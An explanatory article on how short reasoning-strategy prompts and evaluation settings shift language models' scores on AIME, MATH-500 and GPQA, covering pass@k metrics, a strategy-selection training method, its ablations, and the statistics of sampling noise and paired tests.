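# How reasoning prompts change language models' benchmark scores, and what this means for capability evaluations

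## What does a benchmark score measure, and what is elicitation?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers and outside testers judge it largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is usually the share of questions the model gets right, and it depends on both the model and the text around each question. A tester can send the question alone or add an instruction, called a reasoning prompt, to answer briefly, check the work, or try several approaches. The same model may score differently depending on which the tester chooses.

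The differences matter most for capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do. Developers and regulators use them when deciding whether a system is safe to deploy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into elements that include the task, the test questions, the prompt template that wraps each question, the operating conditions (randomness settings, tools, limits on length) and the metric that turns outputs into a number. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

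### From a question to a score

*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple problem to illustrate four ways of prompting a model. The problem is to convert the point (0,3) from rectangular to polar coordinates. Rectangular coordinates give a point's horizontal and vertical position. Polar coordinates give its distance r from the origin and its angle θ, measured anticlockwise from the right-hand horizontal axis. The point lies three units straight up, so r = √(0² + 3²) = 3 and θ = π/2, a quarter turn, which makes the answer (3, π/2).

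The evaluator's software first builds the prompt by adding an answer format to the question. Here, the format is a request to put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The frame serves only to mark where the scoring program will search for the answer.

The model then generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens; at zero, the software always picks the likeliest one. Above zero, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, found that at temperature zero, models with long outputs repeat themselves more and scores vary considerably between versions saved during training. It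 therefore sampled at a temperature of 0.6, as Wang and colleagues did later. Both also capped response length, and a response that hits the cap before reaching its answer normally scores zero.

Next a program extracts the final answer, usually by a mechanical rule. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) sent the model's reasoning back to it with a second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and kept the first number that followed. If the model wrote "probably 375 and 376", the program recorded 375. Under rules like this, a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to its ability in maths or science. On one multiple-choice science test, the research organisation Epoch AI gives no credit unless the response contains "Answer:" and a letter in the required form. Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected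 from random guessing, because they so often got the format wrong.

Grading compares the extracted answer with the reference. This is easy for a letter or a whole number but harder for a mathematical expression. If the reference is (3, π/2), a program that only compares characters would reject (3, 90°), even though both name the same point in polar coordinates. Where many different answers are acceptable, evaluators often have a second language model grade them using a marking guide. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe such a system at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute checks the automated grades against those of human experts.

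The last step is averaging. Because attempts vary, evaluators often run each question several times. If the model makes k attempts at a question, and pᵢ is 1 when attempt i is right and 0 when it is wrong, then the score for that question is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

and the benchmark score is the mean over all questions. Three right answers in four attempts at the (0,3) problem give 0.75. Wang and colleagues averaged over four attempts per problem; DeepSeek-AI used 64 on its smaller tests. Extra attempts make pass@1 steadier without pushing it up or down on average, since it always estimates how often a single try succeeds.

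A different metric, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, so it rises with k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a problem half the time has a pass@4 of about 94% on it. On a 2024 mathematics exam, DeepSeek-AI reports a pass@1 of 79.8% for its DeepSeek-R1 model and a pass@64 of 90.0%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave 86.7%. A majority vote needs no answer key, whereas pass@64 counts a correct answer even if someone would still have to identify it among the 64. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a similar spread for its o1 model on the same exam, with 74% for one attempt, 83% for a majority vote over 64, and 93% when a separate scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts.

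### The tests

That exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each year has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. LLM Stats' *AIME 2024* and Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* both describe sets of 30 problems. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems from MATH, which has 12,500 problems according to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025). The (0,3) problem is typical of the easier problems of this kind.

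GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, covers biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote its four-option questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) puts the accuracy of experts in the relevant field at 65% on the main set, against 34% for skilled outsiders with over 30 minutes of web access on average. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. (Leaderboards often attach the 65% figure to Diamond, which can hardly be right given how its authors selected the questions.)

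| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Weight of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | Whole number, 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | Whole number, 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Number or expression | 0.2 points |
| GPQA, main set | 448 | One of four letters | 0.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four letters | 0.5 points |

Wang and colleagues call their science test "GPQA" without saying which version they used. Their scores for four small DeepSeek models are within about three points of those DeepSeek-AI published for the same models on GPQA Diamond, so they probably used Diamond.

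The strongest models score close to 100% on all of these tests. GPT-6 Astra reaches 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the top score on AIME 2025 is 99.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025. A prompt can add at most a few points to such scores, so its effect is easier to detect in weaker models, which have more room to improve.

### How step-by-step reasoning moved from the prompt into the model

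In the early 2020s, testers commonly used few-shot prompting. The prompt opened with a handful of questions, each followed by a bare answer, and the model continued the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a chain of thought to each example, the intermediate steps written out before the final answer. With eight such examples, the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

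They also tested why it helped. When the examples contained a row of dots in place of the working, scores stayed near the baseline, so extra length alone was not the cause. Scores also stayed near the baseline when the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, so the benefit seemed to come from writing the steps out first. It appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often lost accuracy. Even where the method worked, the choice of examples mattered. On a task of tracking a coin through a series of flips, one model scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's.

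Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The sentence did not improve accuracy on common-sense questions.

Since a single sentence in the prompt could raise scores this much, developers had good reason to train models to reason without it. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long internal chain of thought before replying. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. Four months later, DeepSeek-AI published its own training method. The model wrote 16 responses to each training question, a program rewarded correct final answers and the right format, and training shifted the model towards responses that scored above their group's average. DeepSeek-AI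 did not show the model how to reason, though its template required some reasoning before the answer. During training, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives.

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Many now have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples produced with DeepSeek-R1, and Wang and colleagues tested some of these. When testing DeepSeek-R1 itself, DeepSeek-AI removed worked examples like those used in 2022 from several benchmark prompts because they might lower the model's score.

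### Four prompts for one problem

A reasoning prompt given to such a model therefore acts on habits that training has already formed. Wang and colleagues sorted responses from seven models by strategy and found that about 98% either solved the problem directly, reflected and verified, or explored several solutions. Most of the models usually reflected and verified without being told to. The researchers then wrote one short instruction for each strategy and placed it after the question and the answer format.

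| Prompt | Instruction after the question and answer format | A response to the (0,3) problem that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | Whatever the model does by habit |
| Direct-solution | "Provide the final answer concisely. Do not self-reflect or self-criticize." | Finds r = 3 and θ = π/2, and stops |
| Reflection-and-verification | "Reflect on your reasoning and verify correctness before the final answer", plus an instruction to correct any errors | Finds the same values, then converts back: 3 cos(π/2) = 0 and 3 sin(π/2) = 3 |
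| Multiple-solutions | "Explore multiple solutions, then provide the final answer based on them." | Uses the distance formula, then reads the angle off a sketch, and compares |

The responses in the right-hand column are illustrations. A capable model gets this problem right under all four prompts, so the problem can't show any difference between them. Prompts can only change the score on problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes misses.

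Evaluators' standard prompts are often less neutral than the default in the table. The prompt for Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* begins by asking the model to solve the problem "step by step". The *GPQA* prompt in Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluation code, requires the entire response to consist of "ANSWER:" and a letter. A reasoning model can still think before it writes that line, but an ordinary model has to choose a letter immediately, which puts it at a real disadvantage.

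### Elicitation

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does after training to get a model to show an ability, including the prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and any tools. An ability is different from the score a model gets under one setup. Text-davinci-002 had the same parameters in both of Kojima's runs, so it did not learn arithmetic between them. Its 10.4% score accurately recorded how it performed with one prompt but badly understated what it could do with another. Under-elicitation is testing a model in a way that fails to show an ability it has.

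Published scores for a single model can differ a lot for reasons like these. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was reported to score 65% on GPQA Diamond in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small DeepSeek model, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests and 48.3% in tests by Wang and colleagues, with the same temperature and length limit. Chance may explain part of this gap, since four attempts at each of 30 problems give only 120 responses.

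How hard an evaluator should try depends on the evaluation's purpose. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe testing as wide a range of techniques and tools as possible to estimate the best performance a highly skilled user could obtain. They call this a compromise. Ideally, they would repeat the tests for each kind of user, with only the techniques that user would realistically have.

Not every prompt that raises a score counts as elicitation. As they point out, putting the correct answer in the prompt yields a perfect score and no information about how the model would do on unseen questions. The four prompts above don't come close to doing this, because an instruction to check one's work contains nothing about polar coordinates. A hint that (0,3) lies on the vertical axis would supply part of the solution. Worked examples fall somewhere in between because they can either draw out a method the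 model already has or teach it a new one, and one cannot tell from the score alone which happened.

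## How far do three reasoning prompts move scores on maths and science tests?

Wang and colleagues found that adding a sentence or two on how to reason changed the scores of two small reasoning models, with effects ranging from a loss of 11.6 points to a gain of 3.4. The direct-solution prompt caused nearly all of the large changes, and it lowered the score every time. The other two prompts made little difference on average.

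### What the models do unprompted

Wang and colleagues found that most reasoning models reflect and verify by default, based on 1,000 responses to maths and science problems sampled from seven models. The models, which all came out by mid-2025, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used a prompt to classify each response by the single strategy that fitted it best. The few responses outside the three main strategies reasoned by analogy or worked backwards. Reflection and verification dominated most clearly on science problems.

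The classification is rough. Each response could get only one label, even if it included two methods and a check of the result. The paper also reports no comparison with labels from human readers.

The two smaller models that Wang and colleagues used for their main prompt experiment behaved the same way. On the AIME problems, they reflected and verified in 84% to 90% of their responses, explored several solutions in almost all the rest, and almost never gave a direct solution. Following the three prompts therefore requires very different amounts of change. The reflection-and-verification prompt matches what the models usually do anyway, while the direct-solution prompt forbids it.

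### Scores under the four prompts

The two models are Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B for short), which has 1.5 billion parameters, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion. Each model made four attempts at every problem under every prompt. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long on the AIME papers and 16,384 on the other tests. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with the change from the default prompt in brackets.

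| Model | Prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B | Default | 53.3 | 33.3 | 92.1 | 40.5 |
| | Direct-solution | 41.7 (−11.6) | 27.5 (−5.8) | 90.1 (−2.0) | 39.3 (−1.2) |
| | Reflection-and-verification | 47.5 (−5.8) | 30.8 (−2.5) | 92.2 (+0.1) | 41.3 (+0.8) |
| | Multiple-solutions | 55.0 (+1.7) | 34.2 (+0.9) | 91.7 (−0.4) | 38.6 (−1.9) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Default | 48.3 | 33.3 | 93.2 | 47.6 |
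| | Direct-solution | 43.3 (−5.0) | 26.7 (−6.6) | 88.1 (−5.1) | 44.8 (−2.8) |
| | Reflection-and-verification | 50.0 (+1.7) | 33.3 (0.0) | 92.6 (−0.6) | 47.6 (0.0) |
| | Multiple-solutions | 48.3 (0.0) | 36.7 (+3.4) | 90.3 (−2.9) | 47.5 (−0.1) |

The direct-solution prompt lowered scores by an average of 5.0 points across the eight combinations of model and test. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, where Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B got 50 of 120 answers right instead of 64. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 5.1 points on MATH-500, which raised its error rate by three quarters, from 6.8% to 11.9%. Both models lost the least on GPQA.

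Picking the better of the other two prompts for each combination, after seeing the scores, would have beaten the default in six of the eight cases, but the average gain over all eight is only 1.0 point. The largest gain, 3.4 points, comes from four more right answers in 120 attempts. In the other two cases, both with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the better prompt tied with the default on GPQA and scored below it on MATH-500. Neither instruction helped reliably. The multiple-solutions prompt raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 3.4 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 2.9 on MATH-500.

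Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B scored 5.8 points lower on AIME 2024 with the reflection-and-verification prompt, although it already reflected in nearly nine out of ten responses. The drop is hard to explain. The prompt's wording may have disrupted reflection that was working well, or the drop may be chance, since it amounts to only seven answers.

The paper reports two default scores for Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2025, 33.3% in the prompt comparison and 35.8% in two other tables, without explaining the difference. The gap is three correct answers out of 120, which could easily come from a separate run. Measured against the higher baseline, the multiple-solutions prompt lowers the score by 1.6 points instead of raising it by 0.9. The direct-solution prompt lowers the score with either baseline, by 5.8 points with the lower one and 8.3 with the higher.

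### Two stronger models

Wang and colleagues also ran the four prompts on DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model from May 2025, and on Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. They published these results as a bar chart labelled with the values.

| Model | Prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Default | 86.7 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| | Direct-solution | 83.3 (−3.4) | 76.7 (−6.6) | 76.8 (−5.5) |
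| | Reflection-and-verification | 90.0 (+3.3) | 83.3 (0.0) | 80.8 (−1.5) |
| | Multiple-solutions | 90.0 (+3.3) | 80.0 (−3.3) | 82.8 (+0.5) |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | Default | 76.7 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| | Direct-solution | 74.2 (−2.5) | 64.2 (−3.3) | 55.4 (−2.6) |
| | Reflection-and-verification | 75.8 (−0.9) | 70.0 (+2.5) | 57.6 (−0.4) |
| | Multiple-solutions | 80.0 (+3.3) | 68.3 (+0.8) | 58.5 (+0.5) |

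The fifth bar for each test in the chart, labelled "Best", is much taller than the others. It shows the score from oracle selection, which an evaluator could obtain only by already having the answers.

The DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores are probably less precise than the rest. The paper describes four attempts throughout, but all of this model's AIME scores are multiples of 1/30, as one attempt at each of 30 problems would give. If there was only one attempt, each gain of 3.3 points is a single problem. The model's GPQA scores are multiples of 1/198 (163 right answers by default, 152 with the direct-solution prompt), which supports the view that the test was the 198-question GPQA Diamond.

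Even so, the pattern matches that of the small models. The direct-solution prompt lowered the score in all 14 combinations of model and test, by 4.6 points on average. The reflection-and-verification prompt changed scores by −0.2 points on average and the multiple-solutions prompt by +0.4, and no single gain exceeded 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues write that exploring several solutions often brings "substantially higher accuracy" on problems that need new insights, but their scores for whole tests do not show this.

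Suppressing reflection lowers these models' scores more than any added instruction raises them, probably because reinforcement learning had already trained them to reason at length and check their work by default. Evaluators who leave out the strategy instruction will therefore get scores only slightly below those from the better alternatives, but a prompt that demands brevity may understate a model's score by several points.

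### What the direct-solution prompt changes

It is less clear which part of the direct-solution prompt lowers scores. The prompt combines a request for a concise answer with a ban on self-reflection, and Wang and colleagues did not test the two separately. A model might lose points only because it skips the final check, or also because it shortens the working behind its first answer.

There is some reason to suspect the second. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks and found that their reflections mostly confirmed the answer they had already reached. If a model seldom corrects itself when it reflects, removing only the reflection should lower accuracy only slightly. A loss of 11.6 points suggests that something besides reflection got shorter too. Response lengths under each prompt would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy.

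They also do not report how often the models followed the prompts. Reasoning models can ignore instructions about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025), which studies this problem, gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words, exceeded the limit, and still answered correctly. If the models in the prompt experiment often kept reflecting after being told not to, the measured loss is an average over responses that followed the instruction and responses that didn't, and actually suppressing reflection could lower scores more. Similarly, a small change under the multiple-solutions prompt doesn't show that exploring several solutions is useless, because the models may have reasoned as usual.

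### Training a model to choose its own strategy

The prompt experiment motivated a training method called Group Pattern Selection Optimization (GPSO). Different problems seemed to suit different strategies, so Wang and colleagues tried to train models to pick a suitable one without being told which to use. GPSO extends the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1.

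The training data are about 17,000 competition maths problems. For each problem, the software makes four versions of the prompt, one for each of the three strategies and one labelled "adaptive", whose wording the paper does not give. The model writes eight responses to each version, or 32 in all. A program gives each response a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then selects the strategy with the highest share of right answers:

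$$p^* = \arg\max_{p_j}\; \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} r_{j,k}$$

Here pⱼ is the j-th strategy instruction and rⱼ,ₖ is the reward for the k-th response to it. If strategies tie, the one with the shortest correct response wins. The software discards the other 24 responses and computes an "advantage" for each of the eight that remain:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the winning strategy got six of its eight answers right, μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

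During this update, the software also masks the strategy instruction so that it can't influence the rest of the text. This is meant to teach the model to respond in that way to the question alone. Without the mask, the model might learn only to follow the instruction better.

Under this formula, the model learns only from problems on which even the best strategy sometimes fails. If one strategy gets all eight answers right and the other three get none, the choice of strategy determines whether the model answers correctly. The model still learns nothing from the problem, because all eight rewards in the winning group equal their mean, which makes every advantage zero.

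### Did the models learn to choose?

All four models that Wang and colleagues trained in this way improved. Averaged over the four tests, Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B rose from 55.4% to 58.0%, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 55.6% to 58.7%, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another small DeepSeek model, from 51.4% to 54.6%. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.8 points, to 75.3%. Across the four models, the average gain was 4.0 points on AIME 2024, 2.7 on AIME 2025 and 0.9 on MATH-500. It was 2.1 points on GPQA, although the training data contained no science.

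After training, Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.3 to 3.3 points higher with the default prompt than their best score with any of the four prompts before training. Each of the three instructions lowered the trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on all four tests. On AIME 2024, the direct-solution prompt lowered it by 8.3 points and the multiple-solutions prompt by 1.6.

A model that had learned to pick a good strategy by itself would produce this result, but so would one that had simply become better at maths in its usual mode. Wang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the mix of strategies. Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B explored several solutions in 10.0% of its AIME 2025 responses before training and 15.6% afterwards, while on AIME 2024 the share fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it rose from 16.1% to 19.6% on AIME 2024 and from 10.0% to 12.5% on AIME 2025.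 The researchers read these shifts as a sign that the models adapt to the problem. But the shifts are small, and because they are measured over whole exams, they don't show whether a model explored more on the problems where exploring helps.

The other evidence comes from ablations, which are training runs that each leave out one component. The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The KL penalty is an optional part of the training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point. Wang and colleagues' main version of GPSO leaves it out.

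| Training run | Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| GPSO, no KL penalty (main version) | 46.3 | 47.1 |
| GPSO with KL penalty | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| KL penalty, no selection of the best strategy | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| KL penalty, instruction left visible | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| KL penalty, no strategy instructions | 41.0 | 44.8 |

The reduced runs all keep the KL penalty, so they should be compared with GPSO plus the penalty. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that every component helps by comparing them with the main version, which has no penalty, so two things change at once. Compared with GPSO plus the penalty, switching off selection of the best strategy lowered Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B's average by 0.8 points and raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by 1.3. Selection is supposed to teach the model which strategy suits which problem, but it helped only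 the first model. Dropping the KL penalty, which has nothing to do with strategies, raised the two averages by 2.4 and 1.9 points.

Another problem with the Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B ablations is that their nine scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA are identical, in the same order, to the nine that the paper reports elsewhere for the fully trained model under the three strategy prompts. Two different experiments are unlikely to produce nine identical scores, so one of the tables probably contains the wrong numbers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is therefore the more reliable case. With the penalty on, ordinary training without strategy instructions raised its score from 43.1% to 44.8%, and the whole strategy procedure added only another 0.4 points.

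There is no run of ordinary training with neither the KL penalty nor the strategy instructions, so we can't tell how much of the three-point gain comes from choosing strategies.

Reinforcement learning can teach such a choice under the right conditions. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment with two types of problem. One type is easy to solve forwards, by computing step by step, and the other backwards, by undoing operations from a known result. A model that had seen examples of both methods initially chose between them at random, but reinforcement learning quickly taught it to match the method to the type of problem. The right choice is clear-cut in that experiment, whereas an AIME problem has no obvious sign that it calls for exploring instead of checking.

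### Newer and larger models

There seems to be no exact repeat of the four-prompt comparison on a model from 2026. The nearest test, in *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns the request for several solutions. Four newer models were given 80 problems from AIME and the AMC, the easier contests that lead up to AIME. Each model tried each problem once with a prompt for a single solution and once with a prompt for multiple distinct strategies. The second prompt was scored leniently, with a problem counted as solved if any of the solutions was right.

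| Model | Solved with single-solution prompt | Solved with multiple-strategy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 of 80 | 69 of 80 |

Scores hardly changed for three of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight problems only with the single-solution prompt and one only with the prompt for several solutions, and its geometry score fell from 16 out of 16 to 12. The prompts required short, structured output, and Yang and colleagues generally kept each provider's default settings without matching token budgets, so asking for several solutions may have left less room for each. No model could have gained more than four problems, so the test was better suited to finding harm than benefit.

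A different kind of checking prompt did help a recent model. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, gave the model a randomly chosen answer with each question and told it to verify that answer before solving the problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% on GPQA Diamond, with about 30% fewer errors than without the instruction. On 198 questions, that is roughly 10 errors instead of 14, a gain of about two points, which is similar to the better results from the 2025 models.

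Ordinary rewording moves the scores of recent reasoning models even less. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a later Nvidia model, compares prompts that differ in wording, level of detail, answer format and where they place the problem. It covers three models, each tested with eight runs per prompt. The standard deviation of the prompts' average scores, which shows how far a typical prompt lies from the mean of all of them, ranged from 0.4 to 1.9 points on GPQA and from 0.5 to 1.1 on a set of competition maths problems. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant overall difference between three prompt conditions for any of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Those questions test logic and reading, and the prompts varied the model's persona and the output format without asking for a different way of reasoning.

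None of these studies tested a ban on self-reflection, so the largest effect that Wang and colleagues found remains untested on newer models. The baseline prompt in *Beyond Accuracy* included an instruction to keep explanations concise, and all four models still scored at least 95%. But a reasoning model can think at length before it writes a concise explanation, and without a run that omitted the instruction, we can't tell whether it lowered scores.

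## How much of the difference between prompts is chance or selection?

A model's answers vary between attempts, so two runs with the same prompt rarely produce the same score. An evaluator needs to know how large these chance differences are before attributing a gain to a prompt. Selection can also create an apparent gain, because anyone who picks the best prompt for each problem after seeing the answers will find an improvement even if all the prompts are equally good.

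### Sampling error

Wang and colleagues took four answers to each AIME problem, so one of the 120 answers on a test is worth 0.83 points. Suppose the problems stay fixed and the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the average over endless attempts, is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{30^2}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{4}}$$

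The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) peaks at 0.25, when the model solves the problem half the time. If this were true of every problem, the standard error of a score would be √(0.25/120), or 4.6 points. The difference between two prompts' scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 6.5 points. Chance differences stay within about two standard errors, or 13 points, 95% of the time. In this worst case, even the largest loss in the prompt experiment, 11.6 points, could be due to chance.

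In practice, the standard error is usually smaller, because a model solves some problems nearly always and others almost never, and those problems add little noise. For example, a model might always solve ten problems, never solve another ten, and solve the remaining ten half the time. It would still average 50%, but the standard error would fall to 2.6 points for one score and 3.7 for the difference between two scores.

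*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise by running R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 with ten random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws). The model averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Averaging four runs halves that to about 3.2 points, so the difference between two prompts, each averaged over four runs, has a standard error of about 4.5 points. This model lost 5.0 points on AIME 2024 with the direct-solution prompt, which is only about one standard error. If Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B varies by a similar amount, its loss of 11.6 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

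Scores vary considerably between repeat runs of the same model, even with eight attempts per problem. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three repeat runs of an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 gave 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a stronger model, scored 71.7%, 67.9% and 70.8%. The highest and lowest runs differed by 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.8 points for OLMo. No gain from the reflection-and-verification or multiple-solutions prompts was that large.

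Hochlehnert and colleagues advise running at least ten seeds on tests as small as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. They report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the upper figure is probably a full range. Scores also varied with hardware: when they ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

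Larger tests are much more precise. The table gives the largest possible standard errors, in points, with four attempts per problem.

| Test | Answers | One score | Difference between two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 120 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 792 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| MATH-500 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

For scores around 90%, as on MATH-500, the upper limit on the standard error of a difference drops further, to about 0.9 points. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 5.1 points on that test with the direct-solution prompt, which is more than five standard errors. It lost 2.9 points with the multiple-solutions prompt, which is more than three standard errors and still convincing after allowing for the 42 comparisons between a prompt and the default. The evidence for these losses is stronger than the evidence for most of the larger changes on AIME.

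Scores were lower with the direct-solution prompt than with the default in all 14 comparisons. If the prompt had no effect, rises and falls would be about equally likely, and 14 falls out of 14 would happen by chance about once in 16,000 experiments. The prompt therefore almost certainly lowers these models' scores, although the size of the loss on any one AIME test is uncertain. The other two prompts did not change scores consistently in one direction.

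### New problems and paired tests

These calculations treat the 30 problems as the only ones that matter. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimating generalized accuracy adds error, because another 30 problems might have been easier or harder.

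Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. For N problems with k attempts each, the variance of a score is

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{Nk}$$

The first term is data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, and the second is prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers. More attempts at each problem reduce only the prediction noise. For the model that always solves ten problems, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time, including data noise raises the standard error from 2.6 points to 7.9, and it would still be 7.5 with unlimited attempts.

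Comparing two prompts is easier than estimating a score, because both can be tested on the same problems. A hard problem then lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out. A paired test calculates the difference on each problem, then compares the average of these differences with how much they vary. Suppose that, on every problem, the model in the example has the same chance of success with either prompt. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 11.2 points if each prompt were tested on a separate set of 30 problems, but 3.7 points if both were tested on the same 30.

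Sida Wang gives a similar example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Keller and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, recommend going a step further with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models, they gave narrower error ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the actual questions of GPQA Diamond but not on the wider population of similar questions. The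 same can happen with two prompts.

In the previous section, Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight problems only under the single-solution prompt and one only under the other. A paired test uses just these nine problems, because problems with the same result under both prompts don't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the nine would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, would be 20/512, or 3.9%. But the researchers tested four models, and the chance that at least one of four would show a split this unusual is up to 15%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues that comparing more than two systems requires both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

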